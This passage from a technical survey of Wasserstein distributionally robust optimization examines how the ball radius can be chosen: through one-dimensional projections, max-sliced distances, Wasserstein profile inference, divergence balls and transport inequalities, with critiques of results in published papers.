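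The worst-case loss of the memorising hypothesis is its training loss plus ρ, so a valid radius must be close to 1 in this example. With this distance, a radius that works for every light-tailed P must therefore depend on the number of features. With Euclidean distance and bounded data, the radius does not have to depend on that number, and the n log N in Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues' theorem comes from counting grid points one by one.

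## Projecting the data onto one dimension

A linear predictor's loss depends on each data point only through a single number. In regression this number is the residual y − ⟨w, x⟩, and in classification it is y⟨w, x⟩. Both have the form ⟨v, z⟩, with v = (−w, 1) and z = (x, y) in regression, and v = w and z = yx in classification with fixed labels, so in the latter case d counts only the features.

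The empirical distribution converges quickly in one dimension. In the running example with uniform P, the $W_1$ distance between $P_N$ and P is at least 0.20, but for a single coordinate it averages about 0.003. This fast convergence explains the square-root radius more directly than the grid argument for Lipschitz losses does, and the explanation extends to other balls and other measures of risk.

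### The projection of a ball

Write $Q_v$ for the distribution of ⟨v, z⟩ when z has distribution Q. For every v ≠ 0 and every order p,

$$\{Q_v:\ W_p(Q,P_N)\le\rho\}=\{G:\ W_p\big(G,(P_N)_v\big)\le\rho\|v\|_*\},$$

where G ranges over distributions on the line. So a Wasserstein ball projects exactly onto a one-dimensional ball of the same order, and the dual norm of v scales the radius. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* takes this property from a theorem by Mao and colleagues, but a direct proof is short.

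Suppose Q is in the ball, and let the optimal transport plan from $P_N$ to Q pair z with z′. The definition of the dual norm gives |⟨v, z′ − z⟩| ≤ $\|v\|_*\|z'-z\|$. Applying the same plan to the projected points shows that the Wasserstein distance between $(P_N)_v$ and $Q_v$ is at most $\rho\|v\|_*$.

For the other inclusion, let G be a distribution on the line within $\rho\|v\|_*$ of $(P_N)_v$. Choose a vector u of norm 1 with $\langle v,u\rangle=\|v\|_*$, the direction in which ⟨v, z⟩ grows fastest. The best plan on the line sends t = ⟨v, z⟩ to some t′. Move the data point itself to

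$$z'=z+\frac{t'-t}{\|v\|_*}\,u.$$

Then ⟨v, z′⟩ = t′, so the new points have projected distribution G. Each point has moved a distance of $|t'-t|/\|v\|_*$, so the new distribution is within ρ of $P_N$. This step, like the norm-penalty formula, requires that points can be placed anywhere in $\mathbb{R}^d$.

The certificate for a predictor v is therefore valid whenever the one-dimensional ball contains $P_v$, even if the original ball misses P.

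### From one predictor to all of them

In *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022), Wu, Li and Mao use projection to obtain guarantees for balls of any order and for risk measures other than the expected loss, such as conditional value-at-risk (for example, the average of the worst 5 percent of losses). Projection works for these measures because they too depend only on the distribution of ⟨v, z⟩. If that distribution lies in the projected ball, its risk is at most the largest risk over the ball.

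The argument first fixes a predictor and applies a concentration inequality in one dimension. For $W_1$ and light tails, Fournier and Guillin's inequality with d = 1 gives a radius of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/N}$. Because the fitted v depends on the data, the argument then uses a covering number to extend the result to all predictors.

For $W_1$ we can carry out the second step on unit vectors alone. The earlier grid argument then applies, with a grid of about $(3\sqrt N)^d$ unit vectors, and again gives a radius of order $\sqrt{d\log N/N}$.

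Unit vectors suffice because doubling v doubles both the distance between the projected distributions and the radius of the projected ball. This removes the lower bound b on the weights that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues needed for classification. With fixed labels and any convex Lipschitz loss, the same radius works for all weight vectors, however close to zero.

### Max-sliced Wasserstein distance

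The largest distance over all one-dimensional projections has a name, the max-sliced Wasserstein distance:

$$\overline W_p(Q,Q')=\sup_{\|v\|_*=1}W_p(Q_v,Q'_v).$$

Projecting never increases the distance, so a max-sliced ball contains the Wasserstein ball of the same radius, but the two balls give the same worst-case loss for linear predictors. This is because the projection $Q_v$ of any Q in the max-sliced ball lies in the one-dimensional ball, and some member of the Wasserstein ball has the same projection. A radius of $\overline W_p(P,P_N)$ is therefore enough to certify every linear predictor at once, whereas containing P in the Wasserstein ball requires a radius of $W_p(P,P_N)$.

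Montiel Olea, Rush and colleagues (2022), in *The out-of-sample prediction error of the square-root-LASSO and related estimators*, define their ambiguity set directly by a distance of this kind. The square-root LASSO is linear regression with the penalised objective

$$\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(y_i-\langle w,x_i\rangle)^2}+\rho\|w\|_1 .$$

They prove, without using duality, that the worst-case squared error over their ball is the square of this objective with an extra constant ρ, which does not affect the choice of w. The upper bound follows from the triangle inequality. To show that the bound is attained, they construct a worst-case distribution by shifting each data point in proportion to its residual, so all residuals grow by the same factor.

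For a distribution whose support has diameter D, their finite-sample theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\overline W_p(P_N,P)^p\ \le\ \frac{D^p}{\sqrt N}\Big(180\sqrt{d+1}+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

The max-sliced ball contains P, so the certificate holds for every w. If the test distribution is within ε of P in the max-sliced distance, adding ε to the radius keeps the certificate valid.

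### The VC dimension of half-spaces

On a line, the $W_1$ distance between two distributions is the area between their cumulative distribution functions. All the projected mass lies in an interval of length at most D, so this area is at most D times the largest vertical gap between the functions. For p > 1, no mass has to move farther than D, so $W_p^p$ is at most $D^{p-1}W_1$. The remaining step is to bound the vertical gap over all directions.

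At threshold t in direction v, the gap is the difference between the fraction of sample points in the half-space {z : ⟨v, z⟩ ≤ t} and the half-space's true probability. The supremum over directions and thresholds is thus the largest such difference over all half-spaces. The factor $\sqrt{d+1}$ appears because the class of half-spaces has VC dimension d + 1.

Montiel Olea and colleagues use VC dimension rather than a grid of weight vectors to control the projection directions. The radius in their theorem therefore includes the VC dimension of half-spaces but avoids the log N that a grid produces. Covering numbers appear in one of their asymptotic proofs, but there they follow from the VC property.

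The constant 180 makes the bound very conservative. In the running example, the radius for p = 1 and δ = 0.05 is 6.3, while the cube's diameter is only 1. For one fixed direction, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the vertical gap directly, gives 0.014. The uniform bound still falls to 0.1 with about 39 million samples, whereas Fournier's bound for the ordinary ball to contain P requires about 70 trillion.

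Montiel Olea and colleagues also give an asymptotic version with a far smaller constant. For δ = 0.05, it replaces the whole bracket with 1.36, the 95 percent quantile of √N times the largest vertical gap in a single direction. They note in the proof that the supremum over all directions is stochastically larger than this one-direction quantity, but the theorem requires it to be smaller.

The asymptotic statement is false. Suppose the data have 1,000 independent coordinates, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. In the direction of one coordinate, $W_p^p$ is the absolute difference between the sample frequency of ones and 1/2. The signed difference, multiplied by √N, is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/2. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 scaled differences exceeds 1.36 in absolute value is about 99.9 percent, but the asymptotic statement bounds it by 5 percent.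 This counterexample does not affect the finite-sample theorem.

### Balls of order above one

The finite-sample theorem bounds the p-th power of the distance, so the radius is of order $N^{-1/(2p)}$. For the square-root LASSO, where p = 2, it shrinks only like $N^{-1/4}$. A distribution with two equally likely values, 0 and 1, illustrates why. In a sample of 10,000, the frequency of ones typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.004. Matching the true distribution requires moving 0.004 of the probability mass a distance of 1, so $W_1$ is 0.004 but $W_2$ is $\sqrt{0.004}$, or about 0.063.

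The 2022 version of Wu, Li and Mao's paper states a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$ for every order p. The two-value example shows that, for p > 1, a proof that requires each projected ball to contain the projected P cannot achieve this rate without further assumptions about P. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, the rate in the first theorem of the revised version, published in *Management Science* (Wu, Li and Mao, 2025), worsens as p grows. Montiel Olea and colleagues point to faster rates if P is log-concave, of order $N^{-1/p}$ in any fixed dimension for p ≥ 2. Log-concavity excludes separated clusters of mass like the two values above.

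For the square-root LASSO, containing the projected distribution is more than the certificate requires. Fix one w whose residuals never exceed c in size, and let m be its true mean squared residual. A lower-tail inequality for averages of non-negative variables gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$m-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(y_i-\langle w,x_i\rangle)^2\ \le\ c\sqrt{\frac{2m\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

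Dividing by √m bounds the error in the square root by $c\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/N}$. A radius of order $1/\sqrt N$ is therefore enough to certify this single w, even for the two-value distribution.

The larger radius also affects the fitted model. In a regression simulated by Montiel Olea and colleagues, where only one of ten features matters, their asymptotic radius can be more than ten times the usual LASSO choice, which is meant for estimating the best parameter rather than certifying the loss. They calculate that the estimator sets every weight to zero until the sample has about 2,200 observations. If we use the constant from the finite-sample theorem in the same calculation, that number rises to about 460 million.

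### A radius that does not depend on the order

For some risk measures, a square-root radius is enough for every p. Suppose $P_v$ is within ε of $(P_N)_v$ in $W_1$. Then we can turn the projected sample into $P_v$ by adding a random shift V to each value, with average size E|V| at most ε. A $W_p$ ball with p > 1 may not allow this, because V can be very large with small probability. But suppose that, for some λ ≥ 1, shifts of size at most λε at every point can raise the risk at least as much as shifts of average size ε. Then λ times the $W_1$ radius is enough, because every $W_p$ ball of radius λε allows each point to move by up to λε.

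*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* quotes this condition from the second theorem of the revised paper. The theorem also requires a finite moment $\Gamma=\mathbb{E}_P\|z\|^s$ for some $s > 2$, instead of light tails, and its certificate holds for all predictors at once.

Conditional value-at-risk satisfies the condition. For the average of the worst 5 percent, shifts of average size ε raise the risk by at most 20ε, and shifting every point up by 20ε raises it by exactly 20ε, so λ = 20. The hinge loss does not satisfy the condition for any λ. If all points have y⟨w, x⟩ far above 1, small shifts leave the loss at zero, but moving a few points a long way still raises the average loss. The condition is unnecessary for $W_1$ balls, so the square-root radius still applies to the hinge loss there.

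Quantile regression fits the condition well. For the τ-quantile, the loss is τ times a positive residual and 1 − τ times the size of a negative one. Shifting the residuals by ε on average raises the expected loss by at most max(τ, 1 − τ)ε. Moving every residual away from zero by ε raises it by at least min(τ, 1 − τ)ε. So λ is the ratio of the larger slope to the smaller, which is 1 for the median and 9 for the 90 percent quantile.

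### The quantile regression bound

The theorem in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* certifies every w and every intercept simultaneously, for every order p, at the radius

$$\rho=\lambda C\,\frac{(\log(2N+1))^{1/s}}{\sqrt N},$$

$$C=360\sqrt{d+1}+2\sqrt{2\log(3/\delta)}+\frac{32}{s-2}\sqrt{\frac{3\Gamma}{\delta}}\,\sqrt{\log(24/\delta)+2(d+1)}.$$

Allowing an unlimited intercept does not change the bound, because shifting two distributions by the same amount leaves the distance between them unchanged. C is the same constant as in the bound that Montiel Olea and colleagues prove for p = 1 under a finite moment, apart from a factor of 2 in the last square root. The bound therefore again holds uniformly over predictors because half-spaces have finite VC dimension.

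A larger s requires lighter tails and gives a smaller power of the logarithm. As s approaches 2, the factor 32/(s − 2) grows without limit. The required confidence also matters more than it does for light tails, because the last term grows like $1/\sqrt\delta$. With d = 11, s = 4 and Γ = 1, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises this term from about 680 to about 7,300.

The exponent of N does not depend on the dimension d, but C grows like √d, so the paper's term "dimension-free" is true of the exponent but not of C. With the same values, δ = 0.05 and N = 10,000, the radius is about 34 for median regression and about 309 for the 90 percent quantile, although Γ = 1 means a typical data point has norm at most about 1. Reducing the radius for median regression to 0.1 takes about 1.75 billion samples.

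For p > 1, the robust estimator has the same slopes as penalised quantile regression but a different intercept. At τ = 0.9 and p = 2, the penalty is $0.3\rho\|(w,-1)\|_*$, and the robust intercept is higher by $1.33\rho\|(w,-1)\|_*$. The paper therefore adds a correction term to its certificate for the penalised estimator.

The projection argument makes the correction unnecessary. At the theorem's radius, the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most $\min(\tau,1-\tau)\,\rho\|(w,-1)\|_*$, or $0.1\rho\|(w,-1)\|_*$ here. The penalty is at least this large for every τ and p, so the penalised training loss is an exact upper bound on the true loss.

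## Choosing the radius to cover the best parameter

All the radii so far had to bound losses, either by making the ball contain P or by certifying every linear predictor directly. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, instead choose the radius to locate the best parameter θ*. The ball then only has to contain some distribution under which θ* is optimal. P is such a distribution, but others usually lie much closer to the sample, so the radius can be far smaller.

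### The profile function

Suppose a vector θ of k parameters determines each hypothesis, and the loss $\ell_\theta(z)$ is convex and differentiable in θ. If no constraint restricts θ, then θ is optimal under a distribution Q exactly when the mean gradient $\mathbb{E}_Q[\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta(z)]$ is zero. The profile function is the least transport cost of reaching such a distribution from the sample:

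$$C_N(\theta)=\min\big\{W_2(Q,P_N)^2:\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta(z)]=0\big\}.$$

The function $C_N(\theta)$ is zero at the ERM estimate, which is already optimal under $P_N$. A ball of radius ρ contains a distribution under which θ* is optimal exactly when $C_N(\theta^*)\le\rho^2$. The smallest radius for which this holds with probability 1 − δ is therefore the square root of the (1 − δ)-quantile of $C_N(\theta^*)$.

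The ball also defines a set of plausible parameters, namely all θ with $C_N(\theta)\le\rho^2$. With this radius, the set contains θ* with probability 1 − δ, so it is a confidence region. It always contains the ERM estimate. Its closure contains the robust estimator too, because for convex losses

$$\min_\theta\max_Q\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta(z)]=\max_Q\min_\theta\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta(z)],$$

with Q ranging over the ball. If the robust estimator were not optimal under any distribution in or on the edge of the ball, the left-hand side would be larger than the right.

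### Estimating a mean

For the loss $\tfrac12\|\theta-z\|^2$, the best parameter is the mean μ of P. The gradient is θ − z, so μ is optimal under Q exactly when Q has mean μ. Suppose a transport plan turns the sample into such a Q by moving each z to some z′. The average displacement must be $\mu-\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the sample mean. By Jensen's inequality, the average squared displacement is at least $\|\mu-\bar z\|^2$. Translating the whole sample by $\mu-\bar z$ costs exactly that, so

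$$C_N(\mu)=\|\bar z-\mu\|^2.$$

Blanchet and colleagues work out the case of a single dimension and find the same distance, $|\bar z-\mu|$, for Wasserstein balls of every order.

If the data have ten independent normal coordinates with variance 1, N times this cost has a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, whose 95 percent quantile is 18.3. For N = 400 the radius is $\sqrt{18.3/400}$, or about 0.21. The rate $N^{-1/10}$, without its constants, is about 0.55. For this distribution, the nearest-sample argument shows that a ball containing P needs a radius of at least 1.14. Four times as much data halves the radius of 0.21 but reduces the lower bound of 1.14 only to 0.99.

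The number of parameters still affects the radius through the quantile. With N = 400, the 95 percent radius is 0.098 for one parameter, 0.21 for ten and 0.56 for a hundred.

In this problem the radius does not affect the estimate. The worst-case loss is $\frac12\left(\sqrt{\frac1N\sum\|z_i-\theta\|^2}+\rho\right)^2$, and the sample mean minimises it for every ρ.

### Why the cost is of order 1/N

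The general argument is a linearised version of the same calculation. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient over the sample at θ*. Its mean under P is zero, so by the central limit theorem $\bar g$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$. If each point $z_i$ moves by a small displacement $\Delta_i$, the average gradient changes by about $\frac1N\sum D_i\Delta_i$, where $D_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the gradient with respect to the data at $z_i$. For θ* to be optimal, this change must cancel $\bar g$. Displacements of order $1/\sqrt N$ are enough, and their mean square is of order 1/N.

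With Euclidean distance, finding the cheapest displacements is a least-squares problem. Its solution is $\Delta_i=-D_i^\top M^{-1}\bar g$ with $M=\frac1N\sum D_iD_i^\top$, and hence

$$N\,C_N(\theta^*)\ \approx\ (\sqrt N\,\bar g)^\top M^{-1}(\sqrt N\,\bar g).$$

Since $\sqrt N\,\bar g$ is approximately normal, the right-hand side converges to a fixed limit law. For the mean, M is the identity matrix and the formula is exact. (Blanchet and colleagues print this special case with the mean of $D_i$ where the mean of $D_iD_i^\top$ belongs.)

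To make the argument rigorous, they use a dual formula with one multiplier for each of the k equations:

$$C_N(\theta)=\sup_{\lambda\in\mathbb{R}^k}\Big\{-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_u\big[\lambda^\top\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta(u)-\|u-z_i\|^2\big]\Big\}.$$

One direction is easy to prove. If the mean gradient under Q is zero, subtracting λ times the gradient from the transport cost leaves the average cost unchanged. That average is at least the average, over the training points, of the smallest value the difference can take at each point.

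The limit law is an upper bound on the scaled profile if the gradient is smooth in the data and has finite variance, and M stays invertible. The matching lower bound also needs $D_i$ to grow at most linearly with the size of the data. Otherwise, moving a few points very far could require a smaller Wasserstein distance than moving all of them a little. A similar limit holds for $W_1$ balls, again with a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$.

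Blanchet and colleagues explain the contrast with $N^{-1/d}$ by noting that the best parameter has finitely many degrees of freedom, whereas the data-generating distribution is infinite-dimensional.

### The square-root LASSO penalty

Their main application is to set the penalty of the square-root LASSO without cross-validation. The penalty equals the radius ρ of a $W_2$ ball in which labels cannot change and the distance between two feature vectors is their largest difference in any coordinate.

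With a continuous label such a ball never contains P, but it can still contain a distribution under which the best weights w* are optimal. The condition for that is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(y-\langle w^*,x\rangle)\,x\big]=0,$$

and moving the features alone is enough to satisfy it.

Assume that y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + e, where the error e has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of the n features. The scaled profile $N\,C_N(w^*)$ then converges to

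$$\max_{\xi}\Big\{2\sigma\langle\xi,Z\rangle-\mathbb{E}\big\|e\,\xi-\langle\xi,x\rangle w^*\big\|_1^2\Big\},$$

where Z is normal with mean zero and covariance $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$. This limit involves the unknown w*, but there is an upper bound that does not. By the triangle inequality, the norm is at least the gap between $|e|\,\|\xi\|_1$ and a quantity that does not depend on e. The mean square of that gap is at least $\mathrm{Var}(|e|)\,\|\xi\|_1^2$. Maximising over ξ then bounds the limit by

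$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(|e|)}\,\max_j Z_j^2.$$

For normal errors the ratio in front is π/(π − 2), or about 2.75. If each feature has mean square 1, a union bound over the features gives the penalty

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}}\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}\!\big(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2n}\big)}{\sqrt N}\ \approx\ 1.66\,\frac{\Phi^{-1}\!\big(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2n}\big)}{\sqrt N},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. Blanchet and colleagues print the ratio without its square root, which is also valid but makes the penalty two-thirds larger than necessary. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.047 for ten features and 0.067 for a thousand. The noise level σ has cancelled, so the statistician doesn't need to estimate it.

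The usual rule in high-dimensional statistics gives nearly the same penalty. It says that the penalty should exceed the largest coordinate of the gradient of the root mean squared training error at w*, which leads to the same formula without the factor of 1.66. That factor is needed because w* is unknown, since for w* = 0 the limit is exactly $\max_j Z_j^2$.

The number of features n can also grow with the sample size N. A version of the upper bound holds for every N and n. For normal errors, the penalty formula stays valid in the limit as long as log n grows more slowly than about $\sqrt N$.

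For logistic regression with fixed labels, the same method uses a $W_1$ ball and gives a penalty of $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta/2n)/\sqrt N$ for features with mean square 1.

In an experiment on diabetes data with 64 predictors and 142 training patients, the formula gave an average test error of 0.60. Cross-validation did slightly better at 0.57 but required fitting the model for many penalties, and ordinary least squares did much worse at 1.38. The formula also beats least squares in the paper's simulations, though some of the figures look wrong. For example, the average test error with 600 features and 10,000 samples is 94.9, which is below the noise variance of 100.

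### In what sense the rate is optimal

A radius of order $1/\sqrt N$ is enough to cover θ*, but we could still ask whether a larger or smaller one would give a better estimator. Blanchet, Murthy and Si (2019), in *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, answer this with a limit theorem for smooth convex losses and $W_2$ balls. Define the sensitivity of the loss to the data as

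$$S(\theta)=\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla_z\ell_\theta(z)\|_*^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

and let J be the mean matrix of second derivatives of the loss in θ, taken at θ*. For ρ = c/√N, the robust estimator is

$$\hat\theta_{\rm rob}=\hat\theta_{\rm ERM}-\rho\,J^{-1}\nabla S(\theta^*)+\text{terms smaller than }1/\sqrt N.$$

Robustness shifts the ERM estimate towards parameters whose loss is less sensitive to changes in the data. How much this shift matters depends on the radius.

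| Radius | Robust estimator for large N |
|---|---|
| Shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$ | Same as ERM to order $1/\sqrt N$ |
| Equal to $c/\sqrt N$ | Error of order $1/\sqrt N$, with a visible shift |
| Shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$ | Error of order ρ, mostly from the shift |

So $1/\sqrt N$ is the only rate at which the estimator converges as fast as ERM and still differs from it in the limit. This makes the rate "optimal" in a weaker sense than giving the smallest error. The shift is constant in the limit, so the robust estimator has the same limiting covariance as ERM but also a bias, and its limiting mean squared error is never smaller than ERM's. This agrees with Lam's impossibility result for smooth problems.

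In *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet and Shapiro (2023) find the same three cases for the smallest worst-case loss and for balls of every order above one. They note that a radius large enough for the ball to contain P typically falls in the last row. They think a statistician should use such a radius only if she expects the conditions of use to differ from the training data by more than sampling noise.

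### Confidence regions in practice

When the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, the rescaled set of plausible parameters converges to a fixed shape around the ERM estimate. In linear regression with two features, the shape is a diamond, an ellipse or a rectangle, depending on the norm. When the exact shape is hard to compute, *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) encloses it in an intersection of half-spaces, using the ERM estimate in place of θ*. This region is larger, but its diameter still shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

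Blanchet, Murthy and Si simulated 1,000 regression data sets for each of several settings, with N = 100 and two features. Their region contained w* in 94 to 95 percent of the data sets and always contained the robust estimate. The standard ellipse from the central limit theorem contained w* about as often. But when w* = (0.5, 0.5) and the features had a correlation of −0.95, the ellipse contained the robust estimate in only 75.8 percent of the data sets. According to the limit theorem, this percentage falls to zero as N grows, because the shift and the ellipse both shrink like $1/\sqrt N$ and the shift in this setting is large enough to put the robust estimate outside the ellipse.

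They also observe that the robust estimates are less spread out than the ERM estimates when the features are strongly correlated, and conclude that the robust estimator performs better. But which estimator performs better depends on the direction of w*. By a rough calculation, the robust estimator's mean squared error in the weights is about 0.02 when the correlation is +0.95, compared with 0.2 for ERM. When the correlation is −0.95, the radius is about 0.196, large enough to make the robust estimate exactly zero in about five data sets out of six. The squared error of a zero estimate is 0.5, while ERM's still averages about 0.2.

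In the same setting, the limit theorem predicts a shift of length 3.9, but w* itself has length 0.71. A sample of 100 is evidently too small for the theorem to describe the estimator here.

### Covering the parameter does not bound the loss

If the ball contains a distribution Q under which θ* is optimal, the worst-case loss is at least the loss of θ* under Q, but it may be less than the loss of θ* under P. Blanchet and colleagues prove that the smallest worst-case loss lies within a constant times $1/\sqrt N$ of the smallest true loss, with a limiting probability of at least 1 − 2δ. But the worst-case loss may be above or below the true loss, so the result gives no certificate.

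An example with a rare event shows how often a certificate would fail. Let z be +1 or −1 with probability 0.005 each and 0 otherwise, and let the loss for estimating its mean be (θ − z)². The smallest true expected loss is the variance of z, 0.01. The 95 percent radius for the parameter is 1.96 standard deviations of the sample mean, or $0.196/\sqrt N$.

For a radius $\rho = c/\sqrt N$, Blanchet and Shapiro show that the smallest worst-case loss is approximately normal for large $N$. Its mean is the smallest true loss plus $\rho S(\theta^*)$, and its standard deviation is the loss's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt N$. (Their theorem omits the constant $c$ from the limit.) In the example, $S$ is 0.2 and the loss has a standard deviation of about 0.0995. The margin $\rho S$ is therefore $0.039/\sqrt N$, less than half the standard deviation of $0.0995/\sqrt N$, and the smallest worst-case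 loss falls below the smallest true loss of 0.01 in about 35 percent of samples. Reducing this to 5 percent requires a radius about four times as large.

With normal errors, the problem can go unnoticed. In Blanchet and colleagues' simulated LASSO regressions, the worst-case loss exceeded the smallest true loss in 96 to 98 percent of runs. The radius chosen to cover the best parameter depends on how much the gradient varies, but a certificate has to allow for how much the loss varies, which requires a much larger radius in the rare-event example.

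### Empirical likelihood and divergence balls

Profile inference adapts empirical likelihood, which Art Owen developed in the late 1980s. Empirical likelihood reweights the observed data instead of moving them. Reweighting automatically gives margins that match the variance of the loss.

To see why, put weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ on the samples, and measure their distance from equal weights by the chi-squared divergence $\frac1N\sum(Nw_i-1)^2$. If this may be at most η, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

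$$\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\ell_i\ \le\ \bar\ell+s\sqrt\eta,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss at sample i, and $\bar\ell$ and s are the mean and standard deviation of these losses. Weights that increase linearly with the loss attain the bound, as long as none of them is negative. Taking $\eta=1.645^2/N$ turns the right-hand side into the usual one-sided 95 percent confidence bound for a mean.

A ball of this kind never contains a continuous P, as noted in the opening section for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) stresses that such balls are not confidence regions for P, yet their bounds have central-limit accuracy.

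He tests this on a stock-ordering problem with 30 observations of demand, which can take k values. To make the ball large enough to contain P with 95 percent probability, he uses a chi-squared quantile with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The resulting interval for the expected loss of one fixed order contained the true value in 99.6 percent of 1,000 trials for k = 5, and in practically all of them for k ≥ 10. When he used one degree of freedom instead, because he is estimating only one number, the coverage was between 94 and 96 percent for every k. For k = 20, the smaller quantile makes the interval about 2.8 times narrower.

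Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, extend this from one fixed decision to the optimum. If the best hypothesis is unique and the losses are regular enough, the smallest worst-case loss over a divergence ball of radius $1.645^2/N$ exceeds the smallest true loss with probability tending to exactly 95 percent. The result holds for every sufficiently smooth divergence, once the divergences are put on a common scale, and for data from rapidly mixing sequences. In the rare-event example, this bound has the correct 5 percent failure rate in the limit. The radius contains no unknown quantity, whereas the Wasserstein profile requires an estimate of the limit law.

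This bounds the loss of the best hypothesis, not of the one the statistician chose. In smooth problems with a fixed number of parameters, the difference becomes negligible as $N$ grows, because the excess risk is of order $1/N$ and the margin is of order $1/\sqrt N$. To get a bound that holds for all decisions at once, Lam replaces the chi-squared quantile with a quantile of the maximum of a family of chi-squared variables, one per decision, so the radius again depends on the size of the class.

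Reweighting also does not protect against memorisation. In the earlier sine example with random labels, a memorising hypothesis has a loss close to zero at every training point, so its average loss stays close to zero under every reweighting, at any radius. The theory of Duchi and colleagues excludes this class because it requires the central limit theorem to hold uniformly over all the losses, which limits the size of the class.

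## Bounding one loss at a time with transport inequalities

A radius chosen to cover the best parameter gives no certificate, because the worst-case loss can fall below the true loss. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves that a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$ gives a certificate for a wide range of losses, including those of nonlinear predictors, once a small error term, typically of order $1/N$, is added to the worst-case loss. He describes the result as the first finite-sample guarantee for generic Wasserstein problems that avoids the curse of dimensionality.

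Gao first uses an assumption about P to bound the gap between true and training loss for one fixed hypothesis, then extends the bound to a class of hypotheses. This argument does not require the Wasserstein ball to contain P.

### Transport inequalities

The distribution P satisfies the transport inequality $T_p(\tau)$ if

$$W_p(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}\quad\text{for every }Q,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big].$$

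A large sample of size $N$ from P looks like a sample from Q with probability roughly $e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence on the right of the inequality. The inequality therefore implies that large samples from P rarely resemble a distribution far from P in Wasserstein distance. Gao calls it a transportation-information inequality. Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, call it a transport-entropy inequality and use Gao's name for a version with Fisher information.

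The standard normal distribution on the line satisfies $T_2(2)$. No smaller constant works, because shifting the distribution by m gives a $W_2$ distance of m and a divergence of m²/2, which makes the two sides of the inequality equal.

$T_1$ holds for some τ exactly when $\mathbb{E}_P[\exp(a\|z\|^2)]$ is finite for some a > 0. This is slightly stricter than the light-tail condition of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, which allows any exponent above 1 in place of the 2, but it still covers all bounded distributions and all Gaussians. On a space of diameter D, Pinsker's inequality gives τ = D²/2. (Gao states 2D², which is valid but doubles the radius.)

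$T_2$ is stronger, since $W_1\le W_2$. It holds for Gaussians, with τ equal to twice the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, and for strongly log-concave densities. It fails for a fair coin with values 0 and 1. Moving a fraction ε of the mass from one value to the other gives a $W_2$ distance of √ε but a divergence of about 2ε², so any fixed τ is too small once ε is small enough. $T_2$ fails in the same way for any distribution whose mass lies in clusters separated by empty space.

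### One fixed hypothesis

Fix h before seeing the data, and suppose its training loss is at most some number a with probability q. Consider only the samples for which this happens, and let Q be the distribution of a randomly chosen point from such a sample. Its expected loss is at most a. Conditioning on an event of probability q changes the joint distribution of the N samples by a divergence of exactly log(1/q). Because the samples were independent, this total is at least N times the divergence of Q from P. Hence

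$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\frac{\log(1/q)}{N},\qquad W_p(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\frac{\tau\log(1/q)}{N}}.$$

If q were greater than δ, some distribution within $\sqrt{\tau\log(1/\delta)/N}$ of P would therefore have an expected loss of at most a. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_N(h)\ \ge\inf_{W_p(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_h(z)],\qquad \rho=\sqrt{\frac{\tau\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

This is Gao's first theorem, which he proves for p between 1 and 2 by a longer argument using exponential moments. Gozlan and Léonard credit the trick of conditioning on an unlikely event to Katalin Marton. The empirical distribution usually lies much farther than ρ from P, but the empirical average of any one loss is almost never below the lowest average that loss could have under a distribution within ρ of P.

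For $W_1$ and a loss with Lipschitz constant L, the infimum is at least R(h) − ρL, so

$$R(h)\le R_N(h)+\rho L.$$

The hypothesis class does not appear in the radius because h is fixed, and the dimension does not appear because the proof uses only the divergence and τ. On the unit cube, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, τ = 1/2. With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.012, whereas a ball needs a radius of at least 0.20 to contain the uniform distribution in eleven dimensions. Hoeffding's inequality gives exactly the same bound on a bounded space, but the transport result also allows the data and the loss to be unbounded.

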